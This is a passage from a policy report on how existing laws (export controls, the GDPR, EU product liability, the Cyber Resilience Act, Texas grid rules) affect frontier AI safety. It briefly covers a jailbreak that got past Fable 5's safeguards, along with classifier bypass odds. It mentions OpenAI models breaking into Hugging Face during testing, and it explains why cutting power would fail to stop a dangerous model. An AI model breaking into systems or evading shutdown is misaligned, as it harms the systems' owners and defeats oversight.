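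Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier for the reported behaviour. It says this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's figure of 99.9% is more than Anthropic claimed.) When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

The difference between blocking 99% and 99.9% of attempts would matter to a patient attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, compared with about 10% if the chance were 0.1%. Real attempts are not independent, and the company looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which might expose someone who keeps trying. The company also says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

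The new classifier causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their routine defensive work, and the new classifier probably makes the model less useful to them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers consider both "extraordinarily strong". This is weak evidence of improvement, because the praise covers the old safeguards too. The praise is also in some tension with the order, which another part of the department had imposed because those safeguards seemed inadequate.

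Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, and will assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for it.
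- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The order was only partly responsible for these commitments. Anthropic had been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it says the commitments combine this existing work with new proposals. They are also promises, with no stated penalty for breaking them.

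Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity score for jailbreaks. The proposed score depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion reflects Anthropic's side of the argument about Fable 5. If the government adopted the score, a jailbreak like Amazon's would probably rate low, and officials would find it harder to justify another order like the one in June.

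### Did Fable 5 become safer?

The new classifier probably made Fable 5 safer, but by Anthropic's account the gain was small. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, stopping Fable 5 from doing it does little to hinder an attacker. Blocked requests even go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If the government was right about the danger, the classifier prevented something much worse, but the evidence for that is still secret.

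The 99% figure covers only one technique and comes from the company that wanted to get its product back on sale, so it doesn't settle how much the safeguards improved. To measure the improvement, an independent tester would have to try a wide range of jailbreaks on the old and new versions, then publish the success rates and false alarms for both. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a jailbreak that unlocked a broad range of harmful behaviour in Fable 5. It also said that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

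The order probably caused the change. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and knew that the new classifier would annoy its customers, so it had little commercial reason to train one quickly. It might have dealt with the technique eventually, since it updates its classifiers as it learns of new jailbreaks. In that case, the order made the fix come sooner and perhaps made the classifier stricter. But if Sacks is right that the company had refused to act, it would not have made the fix without the order.

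But the shutdown also took a defensive tool away from the people it was meant to help. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, or longer if they weren't on the government's list. Attackers lost access to Fable 5 too, though Anthropic says they could have used several other models to do what the Amazon report described. The R Street Institute also expects a slower downside, because foreign governments have now seen that the US government can switch off an American model overnight, which gives them a reason to build or buy their own. Whether that harms safety depends on those models' safeguards, which an American export order can't improve.

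Anthropic's promise to give government testers early access to its models could improve safety more than the classifier does. Testers could find a bypass before a model goes on sale, when Anthropic can fix it without cutting off users' access.

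## What do privacy, product and electricity rules already require of AI companies?

European privacy law led OpenAI to ask ChatGPT's users about their age. European product law gives AI companies a financial reason to test their products and a duty to report some security failures. A Texas electricity law lets the grid operator have a large data centre cut off during a power shortage. These rules affect frontier developers to very different degrees, and none of them requires a developer to test a model for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

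### Italy's stop on ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects personal data while letting it move freely between EU countries. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people inside it. A developer that trains a model on personal data has to follow the GDPR, and so does a deployer whose customers type personal details into a chatbot.

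On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency procedure to bar OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and that the service did not check ages, so children could get answers unsuited to them. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate.

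On 11 April, the Garante listed nine measures and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had taken seven of them, which were due by 30 April (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the ban. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) listed the changes OpenAI had made by then.

| Change | Does it concern safety? |
|---|---|
| A page telling users and non-users what personal data OpenAI trains its models on | No |
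| A privacy notice that people can read before they sign up, and a welcome screen linking to it | No |
| A different legal basis for training on personal data, which lets people opt out | No |
| An online form for objecting to the use of one's data in training | No |
| Deletion of false personal information that OpenAI can't correct | Slightly, because false claims about a person can do harm |
| A setting that keeps a user's conversations out of training | Slightly, because the model has fewer private details to reveal |
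| An age gate, where users confirm that they are over 13 and that any minor has a parent's consent | Yes |

The age gate is the only change that resembles a safeguard, but it is weak. It restricts who may use ChatGPT but doesn't change the model's answers, and a 12-year-old can get through by lying. The Garante knew this, so it also asked for a plan to verify ages properly, with work to start by 30 September 2023. That plan and a public information campaign were still outstanding when the service returned, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

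The other changes mostly gave people more information and control, which is what a privacy law is for. Lewis Silkin noted that the objection form worked, but that outsiders could not tell whether submitting it had any effect inside the system. According to the Garante's statement, quoted by ANSA (2023), OpenAI extended the extra information beyond Italy to people across Europe and, in some cases, outside it.

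Other GDPR duties are closer to security and incident-reporting requirements. Companies must protect personal data and generally have to notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours. These duties may also cover model weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone can extract people's details from a model, a thief who copies its weights has taken personal data. But the GDPR does not require developers to protect a model that contains no personal data, however dangerous its abilities.

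The Italian ban worked much like the American export order on Anthropic three years later. In both cases, officials stopped a company from offering a product and allowed it back within weeks, after the company had changed it. But the Garante published its conditions and deadlines in advance, so OpenAI and everyone else knew what would end the ban.

### What became of the fine

The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024, which it announced on 20 December. It also ordered a six-month information campaign. According to the decision, OpenAI had failed to:

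- notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach
- identify a legal basis for training its models before it began
- explain clearly how it used personal data
- set up a system to verify users' ages
- run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether any of this was true. It based the annulment on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company handling data across several EU countries answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, just under three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

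The Garante argued that Ireland had taken over only continuing breaches, and that Italy could still punish those that had ended. The court disagreed, holding that a case must move to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. It noted that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the alleged breaches in detail just to determine which authority could investigate them.

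Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action on generative AI under the GDPR. The Irish authority could now pursue the same complaints, but critics have long accused it of slow enforcement, according to PPC Land. The campaign group noyb claimed in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, though many of those fines were under appeal.

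The ruling does not affect the 2023 ban. The court also pointed out that any national authority can still take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people. This is the emergency power that led to changes in ChatGPT within a month. The fine came 18 months after those changes, and OpenAI never had to pay it.

### Liability for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. Its stated aims are a well-functioning internal market and a high level of consumer protection. It determines who pays when a product injures someone. It doesn't require anyone to test anything, so any safety gain comes from companies trying to avoid having to pay.

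For AI, the main change is that software counts as a product, even when it runs on the seller's servers. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

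The directive applies to makers of finished products and components, and to companies that sell someone else's product under their own name. Suppose a software company builds a tool for sorting hospital patients on top of a frontier model, and a defect in the model leads to a patient's injury. The patient can claim full compensation from the software company, the model's developer or both. The developer is not liable if it proves that the tool's design, or the instructions the software company gave it, caused the defect. The contract between the two companies cannot reduce what the patient may claim.

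The directive therefore applies directly to frontier developers, whereas many general business rules bind only deployers. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from an importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The main gap is free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a business builds such a model into a product, the business is liable for the model's defects, but the model's developers are not.

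### How liability creates a reason to test

Suppose 200,000 people use an AI tool that advises patients on their doses of medicine. Each year a defect injures ten of them, and the average compensation is €300,000. Tests costing €1 million would let the company prevent six of those injuries. If every victim claims and wins, the tests save €1.8 million in compensation, which is more than they cost. If only one victim in five does, they save €360,000, and the company is financially better off letting the injuries happen.

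Testing is therefore worth more to the company when victims are more likely to win in court, and the directive improves their chances. A claimant with a plausible case can make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The directive gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

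These rules on evidence could also discourage testing, since a claimant could use a record of a known flaw against the company. But a company gains little by staying ignorant. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the court judges this by the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company knew. A developer that skips a well-known test therefore can't use this defence for a flaw the test would have revealed.

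This defence is more worrying for frontier models, because methods for testing them are immature. If no known test could have revealed that a model would behave dangerously, the developer owes nothing under the directive. Countries whose laws already exclude the defence can keep excluding it, as Finland plans to do, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Any new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products and justified by the public interest.

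Companies also have a reason to keep testing after release. The maker of a kettle can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the kettle. A software company can't use this defence if the defect comes from software it still controls, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps that control for as long as it offers the model. It also can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a defect in its product.

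### Harm that the directive does not cover

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They can't claim for financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

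These limits exclude much of what worries governments about frontier models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which would have had no claim under these rules because it is a company. The models were also being tested at the time, and the directive does not make a company liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service. Damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, and liability beyond that amount gives the developer no further reason to be careful.

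It is also unclear whether a harmful answer can make a chatbot defective under the new directive, which counts software as a product but not information. No court has yet settled the question. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case under the old law in which the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court decided that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, and a claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it.

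The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product. In October 2026, members of the Parliament were divided over whether to revive the idea. A Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

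Italy has acted on its own to adopt rules directly about AI, alongside the general product law. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there can obtain evidence, rely on a presumption that the system caused the harm, and claim directly from the company's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The decree that grants these rights also makes it a crime to leave out compulsory safeguards or human oversight on a high-risk AI system if that endangers life or safety.

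### Security reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act aims to make connected products harder to hack, and is due to replace the security requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive. It applies mainly to manufacturers of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with lighter duties for importers and distributors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later.

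The resulting safety measure is incident reporting. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to meet security requirements and deal with flaws throughout a product's support period. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act reaches a frontier developer that sells software for people to install, such as a phone app or a coding tool. It can also cover the servers behind an app if the developer designed the server software and the app can't perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot that people use only through a website is mostly outside its scope. Even for an app, the Act concerns weaknesses that attackers can exploit. A developer probably doesn't have to report a user who talks a model into explaining how to make a weapon, because that user has not necessarily broken into any system. The duty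 to report would be much clearer if someone stole a password database.

### How the dates compare with the AI Act

The EU had planned to apply the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before the new liability rules. These duties, which include risk management, logging and human oversight, cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. But a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, six days before the first were due. The separate duties for frontier models under Article 55 were already in force and remained so.

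| Date | Law | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Unchanged |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Liability without fault for software | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements for products | Unchanged |
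| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

A general product law will therefore apply to AI almost a year before the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, and nearly 20 months before those for AI in medical devices. The delay also temporarily weakens the liability rules. Courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a compulsory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. The directive's examples include a product without legally required logging. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, claimants should be able to establish this presumption by showing a breach of them, but until then they have to rely on other requirements.

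The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Older products stay under the 1985 law, so both laws will apply for about ten years. The overlap should be much shorter for frontier models, because developers replace them often. A product substantially modified by a software update also counts as new.

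National governments had to write the directive into their own laws by the same date. In June 2026 Faegre Drinker found that only Hungary had finished, while 13 countries, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. Germany's parliament held its first reading of a bill on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. In late October Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) still described Spain as at an early stage. Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government had said it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)).

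These delays matter because a directive is addressed to governments, so someone injured in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't rely on it against a company. Judges there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The new national laws will also differ. Drafts in Sweden and Finland would let a court ease the burden of proof for a claimant who faces difficulties, without requiring them to be "excessive" as the directive does, which would make claims easier to win there.

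Britain may also start treating software and AI as products under its law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed this change. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year.

### Cutting off a data centre in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, aims to keep the electricity grid reliable as large new users connect, and to stop other customers from paying for power lines that a cancelled data centre leaves unused. The law applies in the area run by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid.

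The threshold is 75 megawatts of demand, enough to run about 50,000 advanced AI chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the detailed rules and can choose a lower threshold for its standards on connecting new sites.

ERCOT orders cuts in demand, and the local utility carries them out. In the most drastic case, called "firm load shed", ERCOT is so short of power that it has utilities black out customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Large sites that connect after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial users, must have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand during firm load shed. Earlier in an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available through the market, it can direct large users with substantial backup generators to run on those generators or reduce their consumption. The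 law also provides for ERCOT to pay large users that volunteer to cut demand when it expects an emergency.

This authority would be a poor tool for shutting down an AI system, because a shortage of electricity is the only ground for an order. If a model in a Texas data centre started hacking hospitals while power was plentiful, ERCOT would have no grounds to act and probably would not know about it. During a shortage, it could cut off a data centre whose models were causing no harm.

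An order to cut power also applies to a site, so the developer could run the model elsewhere, such as in another state. The weights would remain on disk, and the model could run again when the power returned. The order would stop other customers' programs in the same building too, perhaps including some that a hospital needs.

A data centre that switches to backup generators draws nothing from the grid, which solves ERCOT's problem, but its AI models can keep running for as long as the fuel lasts. Switching to generators is one way to comply with the Texas law, though it would be a failure for someone trying to stop a dangerous model. The law gives data centre owners another reason to install generators, since they lose less work in an emergency. More generators would make it harder to stop a model by cutting the power.

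The law applies to whoever takes the electricity for the site. A frontier developer that owns its data centre is covered directly, but one that rents computing power, as Anthropic does from Amazon, is affected only through its supplier. The equipment could still be useful if legislators later wanted a safety shutdown, since utilities would already have a way to cut off large sites. Using it for that purpose would require a new law and control over the generators.

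## How long does safety take to arrive by this route?

Officials who already had authority over a company have used it to get a change within weeks. When they had to write a rule for a whole industry first, it usually took between one and a half and nearly nine years before companies had to comply. Evidence that people are safer comes later still, and there is none yet for AI.

### Three lags

- Dormant time runs from a law's enactment to the decision to use it for safety.
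- Preparation time runs from that decision to the day someone has to comply.
- Measurement time runs from that day to the end of the first period for which researchers have estimated an effect on safety.

The security provisions in the EU's radio law, for example, went unused from April 2014 until October 2021. Manufacturers then had until August 2025 to comply, and the period for measuring the results has not ended.

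Some rules have no dormant time. Congress wrote the health-data clause into the 1996 law itself, and nobody decided to use exhaust limits to prevent deaths in garages. Their preparation time starts at enactment. The year in brackets is the year of enactment.

| Case | Dormant time | Preparation time | Measurement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unleaded petrol rule (US, 1970) | 2 years | 1½ years | 5½ years, for lead in blood |
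| Health limits on lead in petrol (US, 1970) | 3 years | Nearly 6 years | 9 years, for lead in petrol |
| Exhaust limits and carbon monoxide deaths (US, 1970) | No decision | About 4 years | 12 years |
| 55 mph limit (US, 1974) | No decision | Under a year | Under a year |
| Fuel economy standards (US, 1975) | No decision | 2 to 3 years | Studies disagree on the direction |
| Health-data Security Rule (US, 1996) | None | 8 years 8 months | No measurement |
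| FTC cases on data security (US, 1938) | 64 years | None, but one company at a time | No measurement |
| Security rules for radio equipment (EU, 2014) | 7½ years | Nearly 4 years | No measurement yet |
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT under the GDPR (EU, 2016) | Nearly 7 years | None | No measurement; age gate after 29 days |
| Export order on Fable 5 (US, 2018) | Nearly 8 years | None | No measurement of misuse; new classifier after 18 days |
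| Liability for defective software (EU, 2024) | None | About 2 years | Too early |
| Incident reports under the Cyber Resilience Act (EU, 2024) | None | About 2 years | No measurement yet |
| Power cuts to data centres (Texas, 2025) | No use for AI safety so far | | |

### Using a power and writing a rule

The FTC, Italy's Garante and the US Commerce Department each acted against a single company under a law already in force, so they had almost nothing to prepare. HHS and the European Commission were setting requirements for thousands of organisations, so they had to consult those organisations, settle the technical details and give them time to change their equipment. A court challenge also delayed the EPA's health limits on lead by more than a year.

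A power can lie dormant for a long time and still be quick to use. Nobody could have applied the 1938 ban on unfair practices to stolen computer records in 1940, because there were no such records yet. For a new danger, the time between the first sign of trouble and the order is a more useful measure. The Garante acted ten days after ChatGPT exposed users' data, and Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5.

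But an order covers only the company that receives it. Up to 2015, the FTC averaged about four data security cases a year in an economy with millions of businesses. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so a government could more easily deal with them one by one, but it would have to start again with each new company or problem.

New laws can also be quick if they are simple. The national speed limit went from proposal to law in about two months, because Congress only had to agree on a number. California's SB 53 took effect within four months of becoming law, partly because developers write their own frameworks under it.

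How long it takes to measure a safety effect depends heavily on whether someone was already collecting the relevant data. American authorities recorded road deaths every year, so the drop in 1974 was visible almost at once, although it took another ten years to estimate how much the speed limit had contributed. HHS lacked figures on the security of health records before its rule, and no later study can recover them. Safety changes could spread faster in AI than in cars, because old cars stay on the road for years, while a change to a hosted model reaches every user on the same day. To measure the effect, though, researchers would need to know how often people misused the model before the change.

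### How long rules and standards take

American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and then issue a final version. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 rules that four agencies had issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average.

Rules from the SEC, which regulates financial markets, took just over a year on average, compared with five and a half years at the EPA and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The quickest rule, on online forums for shareholders, took eight months. The slowest, on drug labels for doctors, took nearly 14 years. About 60% of the total time passed before the agencies published a draft.

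One of the 16 was a fuel economy rule for light trucks, which took NHTSA two years and four months. But GAO points out that NHTSA had been working on such rules since the 1970s. An agency writing its first rule on frontier models would lack that experience.

Even the four-year figure leaves out time before and after the rulemaking. Officials told GAO that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally begins. After it ends, companies need time to comply, which added more than two years for the health-data rule.

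Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure from a later starting point. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that economically significant rules take about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the EPA. When an agency asks for views before drafting a rule, the average is 4.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. Legal Planet cautions that this extra step may not cause the delay, since agencies may take it mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

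The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes that federal rulemaking is generally slow. It found a median of 13 months, although a few rules that agencies issued instantly helped lower that figure, and it considers long delays a problem at particular agencies. Its most extreme example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards, expects resistance from industry and moves carefully. OSHA's four rules in the period studied took a decade on average. Over the longer period from 1981 to 2010, its standards took more than seven years on average and ranged from 15 months to 19 years, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012).

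The Cato Institute is probably right about routine rules, but a rule requiring safeguards for frontier models would be more like a workplace safety standard, because it would be technical, new and expensive for powerful companies. Four years is therefore a reasonable guess for such a rule, and it could easily take longer.

Deadlines don't reliably make agencies act on time. A court order made the EPA issue its lead rule within 30 days, but HHS missed Congress's deadline on health data by five years. Agencies can sometimes save time by skipping the draft. The Commerce Department issued its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the agency has responded to comments.

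In the EU, companies often wait for technical standards as well as for the law. A standard takes six years on average, about three of them for drafting, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025). A figure of eight years was circulating when the European Parliament's internal market committee discussed the problem in March 2026. CEN and CENELEC, two of the organisations that write the standards, replied in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), putting the figure at 6.1 years, including the time the Commission spends requesting, assessing and publishing a standard.

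The European Commission blames poor drafts, coordination problems and the extra checks it introduced after court rulings for delays. It also considers the system itself weak because EU law lets it send requests to only three organisations, and it has few alternatives if they are late. The radio security standards took two years and five months from request to acceptance, less than half the average, and still delayed the duty by a year.

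Laws written specifically for AI have the same problem. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards organisations missed that deadline and a later one. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A year later only one had come out, on quality management. Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

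The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which include the frontier models, by October 2026. If it requested them in January 2027 and they took the average time, they would be ready in early 2033. Until then, developers can follow the code of practice, but that doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

### What AI does in the meantime

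METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 could manage tasks of about four minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. The length grew 180-fold in just under three years. Over roughly the same period, the European organisations had not finished any of the AI standards requested in May 2023.

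On METR's original chart, task length doubled every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Suppose that continued through a rulemaking of four years:

48 months / 4 months per doubling = 12 doublings

Twelve four-month doublings would multiply the length of the tasks a model can do by 4,096. A model that could do an hour's work when the agency started could do about two years of full-time work when the agency finished. If each doubling took seven months, there would be about seven doublings, and the model would go from an hour to about three weeks of full-time work. The 18 days that Anthropic took to get a new classifier approved are about a seventh of a four-month doubling.

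This example extrapolates a trend that may not hold. Twelve more doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would give tasks of about 25 working years by early 2030, far beyond anything METR can test. METR's estimate for that model was already very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate is less sensitive to how METR estimates human task times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied those estimates and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, even when the task lengths changed a lot.

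Each doubling may also represent a different amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. METR's latest tests support part of his case. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgement, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of those tests, describes the models'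 abilities as growing fast and getting harder to measure.

AI progress could also speed up. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it uses AI in its own research. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version.

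The chart measures capability, not danger. A model that can work alone for a week can do more damage than one that can work for an hour, but the damage also depends on the model's safeguards, who can use it and how well its targets defend themselves. Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours makes as much sense after twelve doublings as before, but a list of compulsory tests could be out of date before it takes effect.

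### The cases that nobody hears about

The table can't show how likely an indirect rule is to improve safety, because most of its cases were included because the rule had an effect. Historians write about leaded petrol because blood lead levels fell. If the Commission had never activated the radio clause, few people outside the industry would know it existed. The Texas electricity law is an exception, since nobody has used it for AI safety, and there may be hundreds of laws like it.

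Suppose that, of 1,000 laws on other subjects, ten made people safer in a way that researchers noticed. A table of those ten would show only successes, even though the success rate was 1%. That figure is hypothetical, and the real rate could be much higher or lower.

The lags have a similar bias. A law from 2010 that officials will first use for safety in 2035 can't appear in the table yet, so very long dormant times are missing. GAO picked its 16 rules at random from rules that agencies had finished, so it measured how long successful rulemakings take and left out abandoned ones.

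To estimate the odds that a law will later be used for a new safety purpose, a researcher would have to start with the laws rather than the safety requirements that resulted. For instance, they could list every power over products that Congress created in the 1970s, count the powers that officials later used for a new safety purpose and those they never used, and record how long each new use took.

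## Can a government lawfully rely on a rule's side effects?

A government can usually rely on a rule's side effects if lawmakers gave it the power to adopt the rule. Nobody can get a tax or a hygiene rule struck down merely because it also made people safer. Disputes arise when officials count side effects to justify a rule's cost, or when they use an old power for a goal that lawmakers never considered when they granted it. American courts have recently become stricter about such uses of old powers. EU law is more permissive, provided that the measure really helps trade between member countries.

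### The mercury rule

Burning coal releases mercury, which builds up in fish and can damage the brains of children whose mothers eat the fish while pregnant. In 1990, Congress told the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants from industry, but it treated power plants differently. The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020) explains that Congress was also imposing other requirements on power plants, which were likely to reduce these pollutants as a side effect. The EPA therefore had to study the danger that would remain, and could regulate only if it found this "appropriate and necessary". As with lead in petrol, an indirect rule became a reason to delay a direct one, and the EPA did not adopt the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards until 2012.

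Many power plants meet the standards with filters and scrubbers, which also catch fine particles and the sulphur dioxide that forms them in the air. Fine particles cause heart and lung disease and kill far more people than mercury does. The EPA expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year and valued the benefits of less mercury and other hazardous pollutants at $4 million to $6 million, according to Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015). The agency valued the total benefits at $36 billion to $89 billion. About 99.9% of that came from co-benefits, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Reverses Appropriate and Necessary Determination Supporting the MATS Rule*.

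The rule's costs were at least 1,600 times its benefits if only the reductions in hazardous pollutants count, but its total benefits exceeded its costs by at least $26 billion a year. The estimated benefit from reducing mercury was tiny partly because the agency could put a price on only one effect, lost IQ in children whose families ate freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA should have considered cost when it decided whether to regulate power plants at all. The agency had planned to consider cost later, when it set the limits. Justice Scalia was dismissive of the co-benefits, but the Court left open whether the EPA could count them.

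Since 2000 the agency has answered the question of whether to regulate six times.

| Year | "Appropriate and necessary"? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Mercury is a hazard and plants can control it |
| 2005 | No | Other parts of the Clean Air Act could reduce mercury |
| 2012 | Yes | The hazard remains significant; cost is irrelevant |
| 2016 | Yes | The cost is reasonable, and total benefits exceed it |
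| 2020 | No | The cost outweighs the benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants |
| 2023 | Yes | Reducing hazardous pollutants justifies the cost, and co-benefits add to the case |

### Should co-benefits count?

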